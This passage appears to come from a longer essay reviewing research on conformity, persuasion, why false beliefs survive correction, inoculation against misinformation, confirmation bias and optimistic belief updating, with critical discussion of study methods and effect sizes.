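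*Downregulation of the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex Prevents Social Conformity* (2011), a later experiment by Klucharev and colleagues at the same laboratory, used magnetic pulses to temporarily reduce activity in the medial frontal region. Participants conformed less than after a sham procedure. This suggests that the region contributes to conformity, and it is stronger evidence than a brain scan, which can only show a correlation.

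Conformity may not depend on the ordinary prediction errors involved in reward learning. In *Testing the reinforcement learning hypothesis of social conformity* (2021), Levorsen, Ito and colleagues gave the same 25 people a conformity task and a reward-learning task. The two tasks activated overlapping brain regions, but the patterns of activity within those regions were largely different. Overlapping activation is therefore poor evidence that conformity and reward learning use the same process.

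Other people's behaviour can also change how someone values an action. In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, participants who watched others cheat came to value cheating differently as they learned how dishonest the others were, but their underlying moral preferences did not seem to change.

Conformity can also alter memory. In *Following the Crowd* (2011), Edelson, Sharot and colleagues showed 30 people a documentary in small groups and tested their memory of it some days later. Participants then answered questions in a brain scanner after seeing false answers that seemed to come from the people who had watched with them. They gave the false answer to about 70 per cent of those questions, even though they had earlier answered them correctly and confidently.

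The researchers then told participants that the answers had been random and tested them again. Participants corrected about 60 per cent of their errors but repeated the other 40 per cent. For the errors that lasted, the amygdala and hippocampus had been more active, and more coordinated with each other, when participants first saw the false answers.

The lasting errors suggest that at least some participants had done more than go along with the group in public. Still, some may have forgotten the film and repeated the answer they had given last time. The false answer had also become familiar, which could make it seem truer regardless of who gave it.

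### Persuasion and later behaviour

Changes in stated beliefs don't always lead to changes in behaviour. In *Predicting Persuasion-Induced Behavior Change from the Brain*, Falk, Berkman and colleagues (2010) scanned people while they saw and heard public announcements about sunscreen. According to Medical Xpress (2010), the 20 participants were mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and did not use sunscreen every day. The researchers chose a region in the medial prefrontal cortex in advance and compared activity there with changes in sunscreen use over the following week.

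Falk and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49, so activity in the region accounted for about a quarter of the variation in behaviour change. But the study had only 20 people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.77, so the true relationship could be very weak or very strong. Later studies found similar links for smoking and exercise, so the finding is less likely to be due to chance, though the first estimate is still imprecise.

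One interpretation is that the region reflects how relevant or valuable a message seems to the listener. *Persuasion neuroscience*, by Vezich, Falk and Lieberman, describes "value to self" as a possible mechanism of persuasion. This fits the region's known links to value and thinking about oneself, but it's another reverse inference. The sunscreen study also looked at how people respond to a message without comparing trusted and distrusted speakers, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the source.

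In *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex* (2025), participants made an estimate, saw a peer's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers varied how much information participants had and how confident the peer claimed to be. Participants revised their estimates more when they were less certain and the peer was more confident, as a Bayesian listener would if confidence were a sign of accuracy.

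Activity in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex was related to low personal certainty, high peer confidence and large revisions. The researchers think these areas may help combine the two people's levels of certainty. But people made larger revisions when they were unsure and their peer was confident, so some of the overlap would be expected even if the areas responded only to the size of the revision. The finding also doesn't mean that the brain can tell justified confidence from bluster.

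### Is there a trust circuit?

Information about whom to trust seems to be spread across the brain. *Neural representations of honesty predict future trust behavior* (Bellucci, Molter and Park, 2019) found patterns related to a person's honesty in the posterior cingulate, dorsolateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, none of which is specific to trust.

The brain areas active during persuasion may also differ from those linked to its success. In *The Neural Basis of Changing Social Norms through Persuasion*, every kind of persuasive message activated the left dorsolateral and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. But when messages argued against a social norm, the amount of attitude change was related to activity in the left middle temporal gyrus.

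Trust also doesn't consistently lower prefrontal activity. It fell when Christians listened to supposed healers, but rose when people saw a product with an expert. In the 2025 study, medial prefrontal activity was higher when people relied more on a peer. These results don't contradict one another, because the studies used different tasks and looked at different parts of the prefrontal cortex. But they count against a single mechanism that turns off critical thinking whenever a trusted source speaks.

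There is better evidence that sources can change how people value things and what they remember, because these effects also appear in choices and memory tests. The brain studies offer possible explanations, but most are small and few test whether a region is necessary. Evidence that trust makes people miss errors comes mainly from behaviour. In Doll's experiments, people gave too little weight to feedback showing that the instruction was wrong.

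## Why do false beliefs survive correction?

People often keep relying on a claim after they have read, understood and remembered its correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It happens even though someone has told them outright that the claim was false. Doll's participants had to work out from experience that an instruction was wrong, which should be harder.

### The warehouse fire

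Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced the standard experiment in 1988, and Johnson and Seifert developed it in 1994. Participants read about a warehouse fire in a series of short messages, usually 10 to 15, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. In Johnson and Seifert's version, an early message says the fire began near a closet holding cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later message says the closet was actually empty.

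Participants then answer questions about the facts of the story, which show whether they remember the correction. They also answer inference questions, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" Many people mention the paint or the gas, even though they can report that the closet was empty. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given* describes two comparison groups that researchers often add. One reads the false claim without a correction, and the other never reads the claim. Corrections typically reduce references to the false cause by about half, but people who read a correction often still refer to it more than people who never read the claim.

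*Comparing the use of open and closed questions* found about as many references to the false cause when people chose from a list of answers as when they answered open questions, including in a preregistered online study with 323 participants. This suggests that open questions don't exaggerate the effect by leading people to mention the gas cylinders just to fill the space.

Johnson and Seifert also found that an early correction worked no better than a late one. It should have worked better if false claims persist because people struggle to undo all the conclusions they have drawn from them. Mentioning paint and gas only incidentally, or in an unrelated task, did not affect later inferences, so it was not enough for the items to be fresh in people's minds. The false claim had a lasting influence only when it helped to explain the fire, and that influence shrank when the correction came with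 evidence of arson as another explanation.

### Beliefs that outlast a debriefing

People can also hold on to a belief about themselves after learning that an experimenter made up the evidence for it. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. They told some participants that they had answered 24 of 25 correctly, and others that they had answered only 10 correctly. The researchers then explained that they had decided these scores in advance, but people who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than those who had received low scores rated theirs.

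Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. In a second experiment, observers who had watched both the false feedback and the debriefing also showed this tendency. Participants mostly gave up the false view of themselves if the debriefing also described belief perseverance and how it might affect them.

One likely cause is that people explain the feedback to themselves. A participant with a high score might remember being good at reading people, and that memory still seems like evidence after the score is withdrawn. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) tested this with case histories suggesting that people who take risks make either better or worse firefighters. Participants kept believing in the link after learning that the cases were made up, especially if they had written an explanation of why it might be true.

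A thesis by Razi reports that in trial-and-error learning, participants kept learning from feedback marked as false, with a bias towards feedback that confirmed what they already thought. This resembles the distorted learning that Doll found. However, a thesis has not necessarily been through a journal's peer review.

### A gap in the story or a competing memory?

The continued influence effect has two main explanations. According to the model-updating account, people build a mental model of an event, in which each part helps explain the others. The gas cylinders, for example, explain the explosions. A correction that removes the cylinders leaves the explosions without a cause, so people never properly work it into their model. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* describes the suggestion that readers prefer a complete model with an error to a correct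 one with a gap.

On the retrieval account, people store the correction, but the false claim stays in memory too. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes the two memories as competing for activation. A question about explosions may bring the gas cylinders to mind without the message that the closet was empty. Hovland and Weiss explained the sleeper effect similarly, proposing that people remember an article's argument without thinking of its source.

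Both accounts can explain why an alternative explanation helps. Arson fills the gap in the model and also gives people another answer to retrieve when they think about the fire, so finding that an alternative helps doesn't show which account is right. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* reports that an alternative usually reduces the misinformation's influence without eliminating it.

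The evidence on reminders is similarly ambiguous. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, researchers tracked people's eye movements as they read fictional news. A retracted claim had less influence when the text explicitly reminded readers of it. This is evidence against the worry that repeating a myth to correct it will backfire by making it familiar. The researchers think a reminder helps people notice the conflict and update their understanding. But readers who saw the reminder also remembered the original cause, the alternative and the retraction better, which could help them later when the memories compete.

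*Examining the role of information integration* tested a case where the accounts make different predictions. People tend to divide a story into separate events when the scene changes. A scene change just before the correction should therefore make the correction harder to integrate with earlier information, so the model-updating account predicts a larger continued influence effect. The scene change made no difference in one experiment and reduced the effect in another. The reduction fits the retrieval account better, because a correction in a new scene may be easier to remember separately, but the result needs replication.

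### Brain activity during and after a correction

Behavioural experiments usually measure only how much people rely on the false claim at the end, and both accounts predict that people will still rely on it. Brain recordings can measure activity separately when a person receives the correction and when they need it. If people fail to integrate corrections, their brains should respond differently to a correction than to an ordinary statement. If two memories compete, the difference should appear when people have to choose between them.

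Gordon, Brooks and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Misinformation Processing*, scanned 26 adults while they listened to 22 short news reports. One report, about the collapse of an office building, had two versions. In one, the second sentence said that onlookers blamed an out-of-control fire. In the other, it gave only the time of the collapse. The fifth sentence in both versions said that fire crews had found no evidence of a fire, which corrected an earlier claim only in the version that mentioned one.

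Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "measures designed to prevent fires should be reviewed" on a nine-point scale. Average agreement was 4.42 when the report had mentioned a fire and retracted it, and 2.89 when it had never mentioned one. The experiment had no version in which the report mentioned a fire without retracting it, so it can't show how much the retraction helped.

The researchers expected a correction to produce more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which responds to conflict and error. They also expected less activity in the left hippocampus and left inferior frontal gyrus if people stored the correction less thoroughly. They found neither, only lower activity in and around the right precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain that helps people combine parts of a story. Gordon and colleagues took this as partial support for the model-updating account.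 When participants later judged the statements, average brain activity did not differ between the two versions.

The precuneus result has another possible explanation. In the version without a fire, listeners suddenly heard that there was no evidence of one. They may have had to work harder to understand why anyone would mention a fire, which would raise activity in that version even if nothing went wrong in the other. The precuneus also belongs to a network whose activity changes with task difficulty.

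*Keeping Track of 'Alternative Facts'* (Gordon, Quadflieg and colleagues, 2019) reports two more fMRI experiments, with 24 and 27 usable scans. Participants played a newspaper editor. They read a story pitch, such as one about a bridge near Copenhagen being washed away, and then a verified version that confirmed or corrected it. They then checked whether a picture matched the verified facts.

In the first experiment, people rejected 85 per cent of wrong pictures after a confirmation. After a correction, they rejected 78 per cent of wrong pictures that showed the original false claim. But the experiment did not show whether they had trouble rejecting the false claim itself or any wrong picture after a correction.

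The second experiment separated these possibilities by showing the right picture beside a wrong one. For a given report, everyone read the same verified version and saw the same two pictures, such as a bridge on fire (the true cause) and a bridge washed away by a flood. Only the original pitch differed. When the pitch had given a flood as the cause, the wrong picture showed the claim that was later corrected, but when the pitch had given high winds, it showed something the report had never mentioned. The left angular gyrus, a region linked to memory and meaning, and the precuneus on both sides of the brain were more active when the wrong picture showed the corrected claim. The table compares the findings with what each account predicts.

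| Moment | Model-updating account | Retrieval account | 2017 study | 2019 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the correction | Different activity from an ordinary statement | No difference required | Less precuneus activity | No difference found |
| Meeting the false claim again | No difference required | Different activity as memories compete | No average difference found | More angular gyrus and precuneus activity |

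So the results of the 2017 study fit one account better, and those of the 2019 studies fit the other. Gordon and colleagues describe the later results as strong support for the idea that people store both versions. Those results do show that people still remember the false claim in some form after a correction, but it would be surprising if people had forgotten it within seconds.

The results do less to explain why the claim continues to influence people. The analysis included only trials that participants answered correctly, so they must have taken in the correction on those trials, though they might never have taken it in on the others. In the second experiment, accuracy after a correction was 87 per cent with the false claim on display and 88 per cent with an unmentioned alternative, so the extra brain activity did not come with clearly lower accuracy. The researchers had not predicted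 a response in either region, and they warn that their explanations of it are reverse inferences, from brain activity to mental process. They also note that their samples may have been too small to detect a difference when people first read the corrections.

EEG studies have not settled the question either. Brydges, Gordon and Ecker (2020), in *Electrophysiological correlates of the continued influence effect*, recorded brain activity during a continued influence task. Retracted claims produced a more negative signal over the front of the head after 300 to 500 milliseconds and a more positive one over the left parietal area after 450 to 600 milliseconds. Memory researchers often link a more positive frontal signal to familiarity and a more positive parietal signal to recollection. On that reading, people were recalling the retracted claim in detail, not just finding it familiar. Guo and colleagues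 (2025) contradict some of these findings.

Both accounts can be true. A person may integrate a correction poorly and therefore have trouble retrieving it later. To find out how much each problem contributes, researchers would need larger samples and enough errors to compare corrections that worked with those that failed.

### Sometimes people have reason to doubt the correction

Both accounts treat continued influence as a failure, but it may also come from weighing one source against another. Suppose a reader gives odds of 1 to 9 that a fire caused a building to collapse. Onlookers then report a fire, and their report, with a likelihood ratio of 18, raises the odds to 2 to 1. Fire crews say they found no evidence of one, and their statement, with a likelihood ratio of 8 against a fire, lowers the odds to 1 to 4. The reader's credence is now 0.2, twice what it was before either report.

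A second reader, who heard only the fire crews, should end up with odds of 1 to 72, a credence of about 0.01. The first reader believes more strongly in the fire because they heard witnesses and the second did not, so neither has made a mistake. This difference in evidence could explain part of the difference in ratings in the 2017 brain study.

*The Rational Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen, 2020) developed this argument with a fuller Bayesian model and tested it on 101 people. On average, participants' assumptions about the sources would justify some continued influence from the misinformation, and they trusted sources less when those sources contradicted each other. Very few made the whole update the model required, so the argument can justify the direction of the effect better than its size.

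Weighing sources can't explain every case. If the onlookers admit that they mistook dust for smoke, the reader should return to the odds they would have had without the report. Likewise, once participants in Ross's experiment accepted that the researchers had made up their scores, they had no reason to let the scores affect their view of themselves.

Some people don't believe the correction. O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) found that this disbelief was common enough to contribute to the continued influence effect. Researchers who check only whether people remember a correction will mistake the disbelief for a failure of memory.

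The corrector's reputation matters, and a reputation for honesty seems to matter more than one for knowledge. Guillory and Geraci (2013) had people read about a politician suspected of taking bribes and varied who denied the claim. A denial from a trustworthy source made people rely less on the accusation, even when the source had little expertise. Expertise without trustworthiness did little, perhaps because someone who knows the truth can still have a reason to hide it.

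A correction can also be more credible when it comes from the source of the error, because sources seldom gain by admitting that they were wrong. In their 2020 meta-analysis of the continued influence effect, Walter and Tukachinsky found that such corrections worked better. They also found that corrections worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had heard the false claim several times, or when the correction came late. The finding about late corrections conflicts with Johnson and Seifert's experiment, in which timing made no difference, but their delays lasted only for part of one story.

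These findings are a problem for someone close to capture, who is most likely to accept a correction from the source that made the error. That source may not know about the error or may prefer not to mention it. Other people can correct the claim, but they start with less trust and lose more of it by contradicting what the person already believes.

### How much do corrections help, and for how long?

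In meta-analyses, corrections consistently reduce false beliefs, but estimates of how much belief remains vary widely. In *Debunking* (2017), Chan, Jones and colleagues combined 52 samples with a total of 6,878 participants. Corrections reduced belief by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations compared with no correction. Belief among people who had received a correction was still 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations higher than among those who had never heard the false claim.

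Walter and Tukachinsky's estimate of the remaining influence is much smaller, a correlation of 0.05 (about a tenth of a standard deviation) across 32 effect sizes and 6,527 participants. It was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The reviews drew on different sets of experiments, and an average can hide cases in which a correction did nothing. We can safely conclude that some influence usually remains after a correction, but its typical size is uncertain.

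Corrections also seem to work better on invented stories than on real claims. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to Unring the Bell*, combined 65 effect sizes from 23,604 people. The correlation between receiving a correction and holding more accurate beliefs was 0.48 for misinformation that researchers had made up (roughly 1.1 standard deviations), but only 0.14 for real misinformation (roughly 0.3). Nobody has a stake in an invented story, whereas a real claim may fit a person's other beliefs or come from someone they trust. People also hear real claims many times and may hear a correction only once.

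The content of the correction also matters. Chan and colleagues found that corrections were less effective when people had thought of their own reasons to believe the false claim, as in the firefighter experiment. More detailed corrections reduced belief by more, but they were also associated with more of the false belief surviving. This association comes from comparing different studies, and researchers may have written more detailed corrections for claims that were harder to dislodge. Walter and Murphy found that corrections that gave people a coherent alternative account worked better than those that only checked the facts or appealed to a source's credibility.

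The benefit of a fact-check can last for weeks but doesn't always. Porter and Wood (2021) tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom and found that they reduced false beliefs by an average of at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. However, Carey, Guess and colleagues (2022) found that fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada made people's beliefs more accurate immediately afterwards, but the improvement had disappeared by later surveys, even among those who had seen several fact-checks.

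The difference may arise because people in the pandemic study kept seeing the same claims outside the experiment. Forgetting may also contribute, because a correction that people no longer remember can't counter a claim that still seems familiar. According to *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, the size of the effect depends on factors including how often people encounter the information, how credible the source is and when the correction is given.

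### Warning people in advance

If a false claim is hard to remove from memory, it might be better to warn people before they hear it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) tested this by explaining the continued influence effect to participants before they read a story. This warning reduced their reliance on the false claim, and worked better than a general reminder that the media don't always check facts. Combining the warning with an alternative explanation reduced the effect further but didn't eliminate it.

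Inoculation starts by warning people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weak version of the misleading argument together with its refutation. William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. In 1961, McGuire and Papageorgis showed that inoculation helped people resist later attacks on beliefs they had never had to defend, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Reading only arguments in favour of the belief protected them much less. Banas and Rains (2010) combined 54 comparisons and found that inoculated people resisted persuasion better than people with no preparation (d = 0.43).

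More recent versions teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead of refuting particular claims. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players run a fake news site and learn to exploit emotion, impersonate experts and spread conspiracy theories. They later rate misleading posts as less reliable.

But a person could do that just by becoming more suspicious of everything. Suppose someone accepts 70 per cent of true headlines and 40 per cent of false ones before playing, then 60 per cent of true headlines and 30 per cent of false ones afterwards. They believe fewer falsehoods only because they have become stricter. They are no better at telling true from false on signal detection theory's standard measure, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes or no. If they still accepted 70 per cent of true headlines but only 30 per cent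 of false ones, the game would have improved their judgement.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier studies of inoculation games in this way. They concluded that the games made players more likely to call news false but no better at telling true news from false. This would be a serious drawback, since Pfänder and Altay found that people already tend to doubt true news.

Supporters of inoculation have replied with new experiments and a wider reanalysis. Leder and colleagues (2024) found that players became better at telling real news from misinformation when the game included exercises with feedback on their answers. Simchon and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments using signal detection theory and found that, overall, people became better at telling reliable from unreliable information without becoming more suspicious in general. Some of the researchers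 helped to develop inoculation methods, so independent replication would be useful. The criticism still applies to any study that tests people only on false items, because its results could reflect either better judgement or blanket distrust.

It is also unclear whether preparing people works better than correcting them afterwards. Brashier and colleagues (2021) labelled headlines as true or false before, during or after people read them. A week later, labels shown after reading had reduced mistakes about accuracy by 25 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for labels shown during reading and 6 per cent for those shown before. A label is much simpler than inoculation, but the result suggests that people may remember feedback more easily once they have considered a claim. Inoculation can protect people against claims nobody has corrected yet, but its effect fades, as a correction's does. Maertens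 and colleagues (2025) linked the decline to people forgetting what they had learned and found that reminders could extend the protection.

Brain studies suggest how a warning might protect memory. In a 2020 experiment by Jessica Karanian and colleagues, people watched a silent film of a crime, then listened to an account that changed some of the details. People warned that the account might be unreliable later made fewer errors about the film, whether the warning came before or after the account. During the memory test, fMRI showed more activity in their visual areas and less in their auditory areas than in unwarned people. More visual activity was associated with fewer errors, and more auditory activity with more errors. This suggests that warned people may have drawn more on the film and less on the spoken account.

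In a 2024 fMRI study, Karanian and colleagues examined what a warning does while people hear the misleading account. They link the warning's benefit to noticing conflicts with the original event and to storing where each detail came from. Both studies concern false details about something people saw for themselves. Someone who reads that a closet contained gas cylinders has no memory of the closet to check, so a warning can only make them more careful about the source.

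## Do people resist evidence against what they already believe?

Corrections work better on invented stories than on real claims, perhaps because people already have opinions about the real ones. An existing opinion can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence that fits a belief or to give it more weight. It can also lead to motivated reasoning, which means rejecting evidence because its conclusion is unwelcome. Confirmation bias can occur without motivated reasoning, as when someone looks only for supporting evidence but weighs it fairly, or weighs it badly without caring what the answer is.

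### Seeking, weighing and rejecting

Peter Wason showed in 1960 that people search for evidence in a one-sided way even when they have no stake in the answer. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. Many guessed "numbers that go up by two", tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, and announced the wrong rule. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, and trying 1, 2, 10 would have exposed the mistake. Klayman and Ha noted in 1987 that testing cases you expect to fit is often a good strategy, but it fails here because the real rule is broader than the guess.

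People also tend to choose information that agrees with what they already believe. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) combined 91 studies in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* and found that this preference was moderate (d = 0.36).

People can keep a mistaken belief by looking mostly for evidence that supports it, even if they weigh what they find fairly. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022) let people look again at two patches of dots after choosing between them. People looked more at the patch they had chosen, especially if they were confident, and then tended to keep their choice even when it was wrong. When the experimenters decided how long each patch stayed visible, the effect disappeared. This matters for anyone who can ask for supporting evidence, for example from a chatbot.

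Unequal weighing is a separate problem, because it affects people who see both sides. Suppose someone gives odds of 3 to 2 that a diet works, then reads five studies for it and five equally good studies against it. If every study has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of its own conclusion, the studies cancel out and the odds stay at 3 to 2. But if the person treats the contrary studies as having a ratio of only 2, each pair of opposing studies doubles the odds. After five pairs, the odds are 48 to 1, a credence of 0.98.

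Ditto and Lopez tested motivated reasoning in 1992 by giving students a paper strip that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency in saliva. The strip never changed colour. Students who thought an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result than those who thought it meant they were healthy, and more of them repeated the test. They may have disliked the result, or they may have doubted it because they felt well, which is a reasonable ground for doubt. Much of the research on politics has the same difficulty separating these two explanations.

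### Political beliefs in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence* (2016), Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris scanned the brains of 40 people from the Los Angeles area who described themselves as political and liberal. Each had strongly agreed with eight political statements, such as "Abortion should be legal", and eight nonpolitical ones, such as "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb". In the scanner they read each statement again, followed by five challenges to it, and then rated their belief in it again on the same seven-point scale.

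Belief fell by an average of 0.31 points for political statements and 1.28 points for the others. About seven weeks later, among the 34 people who answered a follow-up questionnaire, belief was still 0.20 points below its starting level for political statements and 0.75 points below for the others.

Some of this drop might have happened without any challenge, as with the face ratings in the conformity experiments, because participants started near the top of the scale (at 6 or 7). There were no unchallenged statements for comparison. Opinions about Edison or multivitamins are probably also less stable than opinions about abortion, so the gap between 0.31 and 1.28 may exaggerate how much better political beliefs withstand argument.

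Challenges to political beliefs produced more activity in the default mode network, a set of regions including the precuneus and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex. This network tends to be more active when people think about themselves or remember things than when they attend to the outside world. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that participants were thinking about their identity and recalling counterarguments. They were probably not just daydreaming, since they took slightly longer to read the political challenges (4.98 seconds against 4.74). But people who follow politics have usually heard the standard objections and know some replies, so we can't tell from the scans whether participants were defending an identity or remembering a good answer.

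Beliefs also changed more for some statements than for others. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, was more active for statements where beliefs changed more, and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex was more active where they changed less. The orbitofrontal cortex helps people replace a learned rule with a new one, so it could plausibly help them change their minds. But beliefs about political statements generally changed least, so either region might instead have been responding to the subject matter.

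In the best-known result, people who changed their minds less had more activity in two regions involved in emotion, the amygdala (a correlation of 0.36) and the front upper part of the insula (0.35). Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these regions may signal a threat to a deeply held belief much as they signal a physical threat.

There are several reasons for caution:

- Political beliefs moved too little for the researchers to compare participants, so they used the change in *non-political* beliefs. The correlations are therefore not direct evidence about political identity.
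- With 40 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the amygdala runs from about 0.06 to 0.61. The researchers tested four regions, and neither correlation would survive a standard correction for four tests.
- Political challenges did not activate either region more than non-political ones did, although people resisted them more.
- The amygdala also helps people judge whether someone is trustworthy, so its activity may reflect doubt about the challenges.

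Such doubt was often justified, because the researchers had exaggerated or distorted many of the challenges to make them more compelling. One was that Russia had nearly twice as many active nuclear weapons as the United States, when at the time Russia had about 1,740 and the United States about 2,150. Participants who found the challenges less credible changed their beliefs less, which was the right response.

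The sample contained no conservatives and nobody with weak political views, so it can't show whether the brain findings apply to them. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2019) combined 51 behavioural experiments and found that liberals and conservatives favoured information that suited their own side to about the same degree.

### When another person disagrees

Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength*, chose a question on which few people have strong feelings. Participants came in pairs and judged whether each of 175 properties was on the market for more or less than a given price. They bet between 1 and 60 cents on each judgement. Then 31 of them went into a brain scanner and saw the properties again, along with what they thought were their partner's judgement and bet. An algorithm had generated these so that the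 partner appeared to agree half the time. Participants could change their bet but not their judgement.

Participants raised their bet by an average of 7.9 cents when the partner agreed and lowered it by an average of 3.6 cents when the partner disagreed. When the two agreed, participants bet more if the partner had bet more (a correlation of 0.27, after allowing for their own first bet). When they disagreed, the correlation was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The behavioural results also appeared in a second sample.

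Participants remembered the partner's bets equally well in both cases, so inattention doesn't explain this result. Participants were right only 52 per cent of the time and had little reason to think a stranger would do better, but that would justify ignoring the stranger's confidence when they agreed as well as when they disagreed. Bets couldn't go below one cent, which might have hidden some of the effect of strong disagreement. Kappes and colleagues addressed this kind of problem with simulations, in which an unbiased rule did not produce the pattern they had observed.

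The scans implicated the posterior medial prefrontal cortex, which monitors errors and lies in the same part of the brain as the region Klucharev and colleagues disrupted to reduce conformity. Activity there fell as the partner's bet rose when the partner agreed, but had no reliable relation to the bet when the partner disagreed. Activity at the front of the anterior cingulate cortex, however, tracked the partner's bet about equally well in both cases. So the brain did register the strength of a contrary opinion, although activity in this second region did not help to explain how participants changed their bets.

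The design may have encouraged the bias by locking people into their first answer. The bias did not appear in an earlier experiment, cited by Kappes and colleagues, in which participants could reverse their decision and earned money for judging its accuracy. That experiment also used visual evidence instead of another person's opinion, and an opinion is easier to dismiss.

But the bias can also affect how people judge visual evidence. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020), participants watched a cloud of dots, judged whether it was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence. They then judged again after seeing a second cloud, which always moved in the same direction as the first. This gave people who had made a mistake a chance to correct it.

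In the first of three experiments, with 28 people, the researchers raised confidence without improving accuracy by having more dots move in both directions. Confidence rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, but the people whose confidence rose most also became the least willing to change their minds (a correlation of −0.69).

The second experiment, with 23 people, examined why. Rollwage and colleagues used a model in which a person adds up evidence until the total reaches a boundary for "left" or "right". Confidence in the first answer could start the total closer to that answer's boundary, which would be reasonable if the first cloud had been clear. It could also cause confirmation bias by making contrary evidence add up more slowly. People's choices and response times suggested that confidence did both, and that the second effect was larger.

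The third experiment used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. The researchers trained a computer program to tell from the brain activity of 25 people whether they would answer "left" or "right", then used it to track how each person's activity shifted as the second cloud appeared. After a confident first answer, confirming evidence shifted the activity more than usual and contrary evidence hardly shifted it.

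Rollwage and colleagues make a good case that confirmation bias doesn't require a motive, since nobody has a political stake in how a cloud of dots moves. One weakness of their task is that both clouds moved the same way, so people saw contrary evidence only after making a mistake. Some of those mistakes may have come from lapses of attention that lasted into the second cloud. Each cloud was also visible for about a third of a second, whereas people can keep encountering contrary evidence about a political question for years.

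The studies also differ on when contrary evidence loses its influence. Rollwage's MEG data suggest that this happens as the brain takes the evidence in. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, instead trace the bias to selective use of information the brain has already encoded. That fits better with Kappes's finding that participants remembered the bets they failed to use.

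### Good news and bad news

People might also learn at different speeds from welcome and unwelcome evidence. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people to estimate their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as burglary or cancer. They told participants how common each misfortune was and later asked for new estimates. Participants changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse.

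The learning rule for prediction errors can describe this if it has two learning rates. Suppose a woman puts her risk of burglary at 30 per cent, and her learning rate is 0.6 for good news and 0.3 for bad. If she hears that the true figure is 20 per cent, her estimate falls by 6 points to 24. If she hears that it is 40 per cent, her estimate rises by only 3 points to 33. The same kind of distortion kept Doll's participants following a false instruction.

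Kuzmanovic, Rigoux and Tittgemeyer (2018) used fMRI to look for the source of the difference. According to the research summary *Pandora's box*, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected whether an update was welcome, and this region influenced the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Both the activity and the influence predicted how optimistically a person updated their beliefs. The researchers inferred the direction of influence from a statistical model of the scans, because fMRI doesn't record one region acting on another.

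The main objection is that the behaviour may be a statistical artefact. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that perfectly rational people could look optimistic in this task. They found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own.

Part of the problem is how researchers classify news as good or bad. Suppose a careful driver puts his own risk of an accident at 10 per cent and the average driver's at 40 per cent, then learns that the average is 30 per cent. The standard method counts this as bad news because 30 is higher than 10, even though it is good news for him, since driving is safer than he thought. By Bayes' rule, he should lower his estimate of his own risk to about 7 per cent, but the researchers would then record that he heard bad news and changed his estimate in the wrong direction.

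Another part of the explanation is that most misfortunes are rare. If the true risk is 10 per cent, a person can overestimate it by up to 90 percentage points but underestimate it by no more than 10. People will then tend to correct their estimates more after good news, even if they treat good and bad news alike.

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, accept that both problems can occur but deny that they explain the effect. The asymmetry still appeared in two earlier studies that sorted news by people's estimates of the average risk, which avoids the careful driver's problem. In simulations, random updating produced a false bias every time when most events were rare, but only 5 per cent of the time when the figures centred on the middle of the scale. The artefact also reverses for pleasant events and makes people look pessimistic, as Shah and colleagues had found.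 When Garrett and Sharot used everyday events with balanced frequencies, people were optimistic about both pleasant and unpleasant ones.

Neutral events offer another test, since nobody should be optimistic about them. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, still found apparently biased updating in three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, combined the data and replied that most of those analyses then showed no bias. They also asked 100 people about events such as buying laundry detergent, balanced how common the events were, and found no asymmetry in updating. Their study was not preregistered, and both sides have defended their position for years, so a test designed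 jointly or by outsiders would be more convincing.

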